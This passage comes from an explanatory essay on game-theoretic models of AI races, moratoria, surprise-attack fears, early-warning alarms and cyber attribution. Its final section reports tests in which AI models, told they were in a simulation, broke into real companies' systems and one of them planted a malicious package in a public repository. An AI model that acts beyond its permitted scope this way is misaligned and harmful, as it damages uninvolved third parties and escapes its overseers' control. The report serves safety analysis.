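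(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

If they can instead threaten to answer one breach with permanent acceleration, restraint survives when

*c* + *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*) × (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p* × (*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country loses when both accelerate permanently, and the right side is the extra it gains in the one round when it accelerates alone.

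This example uses the earlier numbers with a cost of 1, and sets *C* to 1, *D* to 0.5 and *F* to 1.5. Restraint always fails without threats, but with them it holds if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. A country that sees a 60% chance of AGI within a year would therefore break a pact with yearly rounds. If its rival could notice and respond within six months, the chance per round would fall to 37%, and restraint would hold even with the interim payoffs halved to match the shorter rounds.

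### What a leader and a laggard would each need

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. In their model, a state that pauses and still wins does so safely, while one that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. One state's pause therefore reduces the risk even if the other races, unlike in the model of Abraham and colleagues. A state may then choose to pause alone if a catastrophe would be bad enough for it.

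They derive thresholds for that cost, measured against the benefit of winning safely. A state pauses, provided its rival does too, when

cost ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* is the safety level of a state that races, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measures how much racing helps, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is the same formula with *sW* in place of *W* and *e*^(*B*) − 1 in place of 1 − *e*^(−*B*).

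With a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), an *s* of 0.85 and a σ of 0.1, the thresholds are:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two rivals who are level can sustain a pause once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Until that ratio reaches 8.9, a mutual race is also an equilibrium, so each has to trust the other to pause. If one rival has a lead of 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy. The laggard will then join a pause only if the ratio is at least 3.6. Above 3.6, a mutual race is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

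If rivals learn that they are far apart, a pause could therefore be harder to start but more secure once the cost is high enough. Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are reasonable evidence of a trend, but they don't show whether any government puts the cost above 1.6 or 3.6.

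Both models have only two players and assume that each knows the payoffs and the other's position. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational, and that more uncertainty about the gap would widen it. They base this on Armstrong and colleagues' results and haven't worked out either case in their own model.

### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

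A leader might also share knowledge with a laggard in exchange for the laggard staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this exchange between two states. Both benefit from ordinary AI discoveries, and the first to accumulate enough of them reaches "transformative AI", which brings a large strategic advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

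Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race. The laggard gets new technology without the expense of research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

Cash wouldn't work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would expect this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

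Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a pact. If they are worth more, the laggard would always rather do research than get nothing, and the pact may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the pact prevents a race only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. When the gap is one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. When it is three or more, the leader would rather race because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

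This gives competitors a reason to lie about their capability. In that example, a laggard three discoveries behind would want to appear only two behind, so that the leader would offer it a deal. Accurate information about the gap would help the leader, and a laggard that really was two behind would want to prove it.

Stafford and Trager find that such pacts can survive without perfect monitoring. A laggard that cheated on a large scale would have to hire people and buy equipment, which others would probably notice. A little undetected cheating might even help the pact by making it more attractive to the laggard. Their historical parallel is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although alliances also discouraged many of the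 others. Critics worry that the civilian aid spread weapons technology, and shared AI discoveries might be even harder to separate from dangerous ones.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* examines a different kind of visibility, seeing a rival stop. In its model, two firms develop a technology whose advance may destroy both businesses at any moment, and each decides when to stop for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by the point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

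If news of a stop travels slowly, racing forever can also be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which, if time is measured in years, firms discount the future at 10% a year and disaster strikes after about a year of racing on average. The danger gives both firms such a strong reason to stop that endless racing is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

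Firms that distrust each other need much faster news. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years, two rational firms can still both stop immediately in equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because faster news makes it less risky for each firm to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If news takes less than about seven months, a firm can risk stopping first. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none.

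*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If the safe pace is half of full speed and new capabilities stay hidden for six months, a firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The model assumes that hidden capabilities create no risk until the firm deploys them, which may be too optimistic for AI that companies already use in their own research.

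This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in Armstrong's model have no agreement to keep, so they learn from a rival's capability only how careful they can be without losing the race. When firms are trying to keep to an agreed pace, a sudden jump in one firm's capability is also evidence that it has broken the agreement.

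METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could calm a race or drive it. No agreement limited Anthropic's pace, so rivals mainly learned how hard they would have to work to keep up. Under an agreed speed limit, they could have used the same number to check whether Anthropic was complying. But they wouldn't necessarily need it, because an inspector could tell them whether Anthropic had kept to the limit without revealing how capable its models were.

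## When does fear of a rival's first move start a conflict nobody wants?

In the race models above, competitors cut safety to get ahead but don't attack each other. An actor that can't see its rival's plans may fear an attack and strike first only because of that fear. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote an example from Thomas Schelling. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may realise this, and each then has a reason to fire first.

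Strategists call it preemption when one side strikes because a rival's attack seems imminent. A preventive attack instead aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

### How much risk can an actor tolerate?

Suppose two states can each cripple the other's military networks without warning. Each decides whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other has decided. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

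| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −20, B gets 6 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 6, B gets −20 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Unlike the developers in the prisoner's dilemma, neither state wants to take advantage of a peaceful rival. If B is sure to wait, A gets 10 by waiting and only 6 by striking. But if B is sure to strike, A gets −20 by waiting and −10 by striking. Mutual peace and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria.

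Let *p* be the chance that B strikes. On average, waiting is worth 10 − 30*p* to A, and striking is worth 6 − 16*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is below 4/14, or about 29%.

Having more rivals makes it harder for A to hold back. Suppose A faces several rivals that decide independently, and that one strike does as much harm as several. A still does better to wait only if the chance that at least one of them strikes is below 29%, so the chance for each must be below about 6.5% with five rivals and about 3.3% with ten. If A puts the chance at 5% for each of ten rivals, the total risk is 40%, and A does better to strike. The limit for each rival is higher if the rivals would all attack together or not at all, as close allies might.

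### How a small fear grows

A 29% chance of attack seems high for two states that both prefer peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a much smaller chance could grow because each side fears what the other fears, making rational players "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other."

They can, if neither knows exactly how much the other values peace. Suppose each state's value for mutual peace is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15, and only that state knows the number. The average is still 10. A state that values peace at less than 6 will strike even a rival that is certain to wait, and there is a 10% chance that a state is like this. The others have to allow for that 10%, which makes some of them strike too:

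| Chance that the rival strikes | A state waits only if it values peace at | Chance that a state values it less |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 or more | 10% |
| 10% | 7.1 or more | 21% |
| 21% | 8.7 or more | 37% |
| 37% | 11.8 or more | 68% |
| 68% | 27 or more | 100% |

In the only equilibrium, every state strikes, although nine in ten would have left a peaceful rival alone. If values range from 5.5 to 25.5, however, the chance of a strike grows only from 2.5% to about 5.3%.

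Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find the same multiplier in a game where states choose whether to buy weapons. Even a tiny chance that a state would arm no matter what its rival did can make an arms race certain. But if that chance is small enough and the states can talk first, the game also has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The fear comes from uncertainty about the other side, so talk alone can sometimes reduce it.

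### Strategic risk

Peace can fail even if both states value it equally and each knows its value almost exactly. Suppose each state has its own estimate of that value, off by at most 0.1. Any state would strike if the value were below 6, which is possible but very unlikely.

A state whose estimate is just above 6 faces a nearly 50% chance that its rival's estimate is just below 6 and that the rival will attack. At that risk, waiting makes sense only if peace is worth at least 16, so the state strikes. A state with a slightly higher estimate then has to worry that its rival is such a state, so it strikes too. The same argument applies to each slightly higher estimate up to 16, where a 50% risk of attack is just tolerable. In the game above, peace is worth only 10, so both states attack.

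Both states in this example know that peace is worth about 10, and each knows that the other knows it is worth more than 6. But they lack common knowledge, which requires an endless chain of A knowing that B knows that A knows, and so on. With errors of up to 0.1, the chain breaks after about twenty steps. Leaders in a crisis are unlikely to reason through twenty steps, but a much simpler rule also favors striking. A leader who has no idea what the rival will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects −5 from waiting and −2 from striking.

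Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, prove a version of this result for two groups that face the choice again and again. Strategic risk is their term for uncertainty about what a rival will do that arises because each side has slightly different information. Let *V* be the value of permanent peace, *F* the payoff from striking a rival that waits, *W* the payoff when both strike, and *S* the payoff from waiting while the rival strikes. If the groups are equal and both know all the payoffs exactly, peace is an equilibrium when

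*V* ≥ *F*.

With strategic risk, peace survives only when

*V* > *F* + (*W* − *S*).

The added term, *W* − *S*, is what an actor saves by striking when its rival strikes too. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this the preemptive motive and call *F* − *V*, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, the predatory motive. In the game above, the preemptive motive is 10, so peace must be worth more than 16 instead of 6. The preemptive motive does not shrink as the errors in the actors' information get smaller.

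Impatience makes conflict more likely because it lowers *V*, which counts future years of peace. If peace earns a state 1 a year and *d* is 0.9, permanent peace is worth 10. It is worth more than 16 only if *d* is above about 0.94. For an actor with a *d* of 0.36, like the company that saw a 60% chance of the contest ending within a year, permanent peace is worth less than 2. If the other payoffs stayed the same, such an actor would attack even a rival it trusted completely.

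### Do more weapons help?

The usual argument for deterrence is that more weapons make war worse and so make attack less tempting. In the model this is always true when both sides know the payoffs, because more weapons reduce *F*. With strategic risk, whether more weapons make attack less tempting depends on whom they hurt most. The next table varies the weapons in the game above equally on both sides.

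| Weapons | *F* | *W* | *S* | Peace must be worth, if payoffs are known exactly | Peace must be worth, with strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | −10 | −20 | 6 | more than 16 |
| More, hurting mainly the side caught by surprise | 4 | −12 | −40 | 4 | more than 32 |
| Enough to destroy both sides, whoever strikes first | −98 | −99 | −100 | −98 | more than −97 |

Moderately destructive weapons can therefore make peace harder to keep, while extremely destructive ones make it easier. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They built the model to explain that contrast, so its fit with these cases is not independent evidence for it.

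The model gives us reason to ask whether a new AI capability would make being caught by surprise even worse compared with fighting on equal terms. AI that helps find hidden missiles probably would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines. Every nuclear power would then have more reason to fear losing its weapons in a first strike.

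### Does it help if one side is stronger?

If both sides know all the payoffs, inequality can only make peace harder, because the stronger side gains more by attacking. With strategic risk, it can help. For two unequal actors, peace survives when

(*V* − *F*₁)(*V* − *F*₂) > (*W*₁ − *S*₁)(*W*₂ − *S*₂),

provided neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. In the equal game, the left side is 4 × 4 = 16 and the right side is 10 × 10 = 100, so peace fails. Now suppose one state is much stronger. It would get 8 by striking first and the weaker state would get −5. The outcome of a war hardly depends on who started it, so each saves only 2 by striking when the other does. The left side becomes 2 × 15 = 30 and the right side 2 × 2 = 4, and peace survives.

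For peace to hold, the weaker side must still be able to do some damage. If it disarmed, the stronger state might get a payoff of 12 by attacking, which is more than it gets from peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel therefore favour "restrained superiority" over complete dominance.

A clear lead in AI might calm a crisis for the same reason. But the model keeps each side's strength fixed, and an AI lead could grow quickly. The weaker side might then want to attack while it still can.

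Outside intervention can also both encourage and discourage attacks. When both sides know the payoffs, a promise to stop a war after some delay encourages attacks, because it shortens the punishment that would follow. Under strategic risk, the promise also limits what each side could lose in a surprise attack, so each has less reason to strike first. Intervention is most likely to help in wars where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. If the victim can soon hit back effectively, a late intervention does more harm than good.

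### When fear deters instead

Fear makes a rival dangerous in the surprise-attack game, but in other conflicts it makes the rival back down. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model of a territorial dispute, each side can hold back or challenge the other by moving in. If only one side challenges, the other can concede and avoid a war. If both challenge, neither can retreat and they fight.

Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back and −20 if both challenge. If only one challenges, it gets 14 and the other gets 5. Compared with holding back, challenging gains a state 4 if its rival holds back and loses it 25 if the rival challenges too. A state therefore challenges only if it thinks the chance of its rival challenging is below about 14%. In the surprise-attack game, by contrast, a state strikes only if it thinks the chance of its rival striking is above 29%.

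Telling a nervous rival that you will certainly hold back therefore calms it in the surprise-attack game but invites a challenge in the territory game. Baliga and Sjöström found in earlier work that hawkish extremists can start a war by spreading fear in surprise-attack conflicts but not in territory conflicts, where pacifists can prevent a war by persuading one side to back down.

In the territory model, fear makes rivals escalate when war would do them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, fear deters them. Baliga and Sjöström add that this result assumes the side that holds back can always avoid war by conceding. If a surprise attack leads straight to war, fear may make rivals escalate even when war would do them great harm.

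The same distinction helps explain why their results on the cost of war differ so much from those of Chassang and Padro i Miquel. In the territory model, a more costly war can make conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid it. Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons could have discouraged a surprise attack while encouraging smaller challenges.

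Some of those challenges can lead to war. China and India both sent troops into disputed mountain areas in 1958 and 1959. Neither wanted a war, but both had committed themselves too far to withdraw easily, and they fought in 1962.

AI rivals could face either kind of conflict. A sudden attack that disables military networks leaves the victim no chance to concede, so it resembles the burglar's dilemma. A public demand backed by a blockade of chip shipments is closer to a territorial challenge, because the other side can see it and decide whether to give in. A government that mistakes one for the other may reassure its rival when it should stand firm, or threaten its rival when it should offer reassurance.

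### How much does an alarm prove?

So far, the states have had to guess whether an attack is coming. A warning system gives them evidence, but an alarm is weaker evidence than the system's accuracy suggests. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack, and that in calm times there is a real attack in one check out of 10,000. Over 10,000 checks, the system will raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so only about 9% of alarms are real.

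Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack tenfold, to one in 1,000. In 10,000 checks there are still about ten false alarms, but now there are also about ten real ones. An alarm from the same equipment now means about a 50% chance of an attack.

In the surprise-attack game, an alarm in calm times means a 9% chance of an attack. The state should wait, because striking is the better choice only when that chance is above 29%. In the crisis, the chance is above 29%, so the state should strike. The choice changes when the chance of an attack, as estimated before the alarm, reaches about one in 2,500. The pre-alarm estimates for calm and crisis are only illustrations, and real ones are probably much lower. At one in a million, an alarm would mean a 0.1% chance of an attack.

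A second, independent reading from an equally accurate system changes a lot:

| | Calm (1 in 10,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 9% | 50% |
| If the second system also raises an alarm | 99% | 99.9% |
| If the second system shows nothing | 0.1% | 1% |

A state that has to act on one alarm in the crisis will strike, and half the time its rival will not have attacked. If it has time for a reading from a second system and strikes only when both systems indicate an attack, about one strike in 1,000 will be a mistake, but it will also dismiss about one real attack in 100. Even with those missed attacks included, the second reading raises the state's average payoff after an alarm from about −2 to about 0.

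The two systems' readings have to be independent. If half of the first system's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second, such as a shared software fault, then the chance of an attack when both raise an alarm is only 66% in the crisis and 16% in calm times.

Fear can also grow as rivals react to false alarms. If one state responds to a false alarm by putting its forces on alert, its rival will see the alert and think an attack is more likely. The rival's next false alarm will then look more convincing.

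### What happens when there is less time?

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported what looked like an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false and did not alert his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes his decision as improvised and based more on instinct than on protocol, and notes that nobody knows whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. Tensions were high that year, so an officer who gave more weight to the crisis could reasonably have been more alarmed.

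Leaders may have less time for such judgements in future. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled technologies to steer around sensors and defences, cut this to less than ten, too little for a second reading that takes ten minutes. Leaders have less time mainly because they learn of the attack later, since these weapons don't fly much faster than older long-range missiles.

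People also tend to decide badly in a hurry. AI Frontiers points out that advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options of the Cuban Missile Crisis in its first days, and that leaders had time to reject them. Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide on using nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) questions whether deterrence can rely on leaders to weigh costs and benefits at all, as the games above assume they do. If frightened leaders overestimate the chance of an attack, they cross the same thresholds sooner.

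A state can also gain time by making its forces harder to destroy. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, recommended forces that can survive an attack and so don't have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory." Suppose better protection changes the payoff for a state caught by surprise from −20 to −12. The state can then wait as long as the chance of an attack is below 67%. A single alarm in the crisis puts that chance at 50%, so the state no longer needs to strike. Peace also survives strategic risk, since it now has to be worth only more than 8. AI that could find hidden submarines would remove this protection and the time it gives a state to check an alarm.

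### Would anyone let AI decide?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI launch nuclear weapons. There are no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might fool it with false inputs. Leaders also don't want to give up their most important decision. US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

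That is fairly good evidence about current plans, though a military might keep a nuclear project out of its published requests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses less confidence about the future, noting that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions and that weaker states might want something similar if they were losing ground. A state that expects to have only a few minutes to respond, or to lose its leaders in the first attack, might see automation as the only way to guarantee retaliation. The paper also concedes that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that states might also automate because it could make their nuclear threats more effective.

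Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a clearly lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect command systems from hackers. They call the agreement between the United States and China a valuable first step that needs much more work.

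But ordinary military AI may affect nuclear decisions anyway. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it can shape what leaders believe before they decide. If AI also speeds up a crisis until people need AI to keep up, it becomes unclear how much control they have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the US strategy for linking its forces relies on AI to analyse incoming information and aims to include nuclear command and control.

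An incident during the 2026 war with Iran shows how this could happen. That spring, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The military prepared to board the ship, but the report was false. Keating writes that an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war."

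Humans were in the loop throughout, but they believed the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always left out how uncertain their information is. AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. In terms of the warning arithmetic, the military acted on one alarm during a war, when alarms seem most believable. The story rests on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear exactly how the analyst used AI, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen.

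Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect current AI to worsen human blind spots, spirals of escalation, and the overload of information that leaders face in a crisis. AI Frontiers agrees with much of this and also lists arms racing, miscalculation and speed among the dangers. The sources disagree mostly about what governments should do. AI Frontiers would prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons over symbolic promises about AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent checks for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball also wants states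 to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time whatever happened with AI.

### Could AI make warning safer?

AI might also reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect faulty sensors. This could be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

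Fewer false alarms don't automatically mean fewer mistaken strikes, however. Suppose AI cuts the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.01%, and states still follow the 29% rule after a single alarm:

| | Calm, old system | Calm, with AI | Crisis, old system | Crisis, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Mistaken strikes per million checks | 0 | about 100 | about 1,000 | about 100 |

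In a crisis, the better system prevents nine mistaken strikes out of ten. In calm times, it causes mistakes that the old system didn't, because leaders used to ignore single alarms and now have a reason to believe them. Each state is right, by its own payoffs, to act on the better evidence, but the rival it wrongly attacks suffers heavy losses. Leaders would have to keep asking for a second reading, even after the first became more reliable, to get the benefit without this danger.

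Leaders also need to know how reliable the system is in a crisis, which may be hard to learn beforehand. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces move in unusual ways and an enemy may try to fool the sensors. If the old system's false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% in a crisis, an alarm that seems to mean a 50% chance of an attack really means a 9% chance. A leader who relied on the peacetime rate would strike when it was better to wait.

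AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Agahi notes that analysts may struggle to process all the satellite and radar data during a crisis, and that AI could do this faster. If AI saves five minutes of analysis, leaders can spend them on another reading or a call to the other side. But faster analysis makes a crisis safer only if leaders don't use it to strike sooner, and a state that fears its rival will do this has a reason to hurry as well.

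## Can deterrence work when attacks and progress are hard to observe?

A deterrent threat works only if the victim can carry it out against the right target. This is fairly easy with missiles. William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't (quoted in Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*). Working out who carried out an attack, called attribution, is therefore a large part of deterring cyberattacks.

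A state that threatens to stop a rival's AI project has to know how far the project has progressed, but the best evidence is inside the rival's laboratories.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, several possible attackers face one defender. An attacker with an opportunity strikes if its gain outweighs the extra retaliation it expects. The defender sees only noisy evidence, so it may raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong attacker. It benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough.

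A defender's confidence about who attacked it depends on how often each possible attacker attacks. Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, the evidence points to the right one 70% of the time, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 60% sure. When A and B attack equally often, evidence against A means a 70% chance that A is guilty, so the defender retaliates. If B starts attacking three times as often as A, the same evidence means only a 44% chance, because many of B's attacks look like A's. The defender then stops retaliating against A, which gives A less reason to hold back.

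When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion. Suspicion depends on how active each attacker is relative to the others, so this doesn't lead to an endless spiral of attacks. If A and B both double their attacks, the evidence against A is as convincing as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium.

More attackers can make attribution harder even if none of them becomes more aggressive. Suppose 70% of A's attacks leave a particular trace, and so do 10% of everyone else's. If all the attackers are equally active, an attack with that trace has an 88% chance of being A's when there are two attackers, 64% when there are five and 44% when there are ten.

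Attackers can also deliberately make their attacks look like someone else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses. In the model, an attacker does best to imitate an actor that is already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to identify, because evidence against that actor is more believable.

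A defender can't deter its rivals one at a time. In 2018 the US Department of Defense narrowed its cyber strategy to focus mainly on Russia and China. Baliga and colleagues argue that ignoring smaller attackers emboldens them, and that their attacks make it easier for Russia and China to hide their own.

### When better detection backfires

Deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and correctly identifies who carried them out. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and blaming nobody or the wrong party, because the confusing evidence would make other evidence less convincing.

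Detecting more attacks can backfire when the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all produce type 1 evidence. Half of the Saudi attacks it detects also produce type 1, and the other half produce type 2, which only Saudi attacks produce. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Type 1 evidence then means a 76% chance that Israel is guilty, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

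Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce type 2 evidence. Deterrence collapses in three steps:

- Type 2 evidence now means only a 38% chance of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
- Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
- With more Saudi attacks, type 1 evidence means only a 62% chance of Israeli guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after that too.

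Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, although it now detects every Israeli attack.

Seeking certainty can also backfire, even with only one attacker. Suppose the United States sees suspicious activity after three quarters of North Korean attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In the equilibrium that Baliga and colleagues calculate, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. Then American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. Suspicious activity without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often when the snippet is missing, and North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities.

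Both results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A defender that secretly improves its evidence can only gain. This gives states a reason to hide their detection methods, although they may also want to advertise them to deter attackers.

### Whom to punish, and when

A defender that decides how to respond only after an attack tends to retaliate too little, because retaliation can no longer prevent that attack. Baliga and colleagues find that if the defender can commit in advance, for example through a military doctrine, every attacker attacks less often or equally often.

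The best doctrine is tougher only after some kinds of evidence. In one example, the defender sometimes gets strong evidence of an attack and sometimes gets weak evidence that is equally likely with or without one. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time after either kind. With the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. Retaliating after weak evidence deters nobody, because attacking doesn't make that evidence more likely. Because the tougher response to strong evidence prevents some attacks, a larger share of the weak evidence is also a false alarm.

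The extra threats should also go to the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A state is easy to deter if its attacks are easy to identify or if a slightly larger risk of retaliation would change its mind. By the same reasoning, it is a bad idea to hold governments responsible for every attack from their territory, as some American strategists have proposed, because anyone can route an attack through servers in China.

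In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder weapon. But the model ends after the first retaliation, so it leaves out the possibility that an innocent state hit by mistake will strike back. That possibility matters most with destructive weapons, so I would not rely on the model for advice about them.

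### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into the Pentagon's networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team. Twenty years later, the Michigan Democratic Party hired hackers to imitate a Russian attack, and the Democratic National Committee reported their work to the FBI as an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database.

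AI developers caused similar confusion in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

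A victim of such an intrusion would see a skilled attacker, could not know it was a test, and might reasonably suspect criminals or a foreign government. These intrusions work like what Baliga and colleagues call false alarms, because no attacker decided to strike, so no threat could have deterred one. If such intrusions become common, real attackers will find it easier to hide among them.

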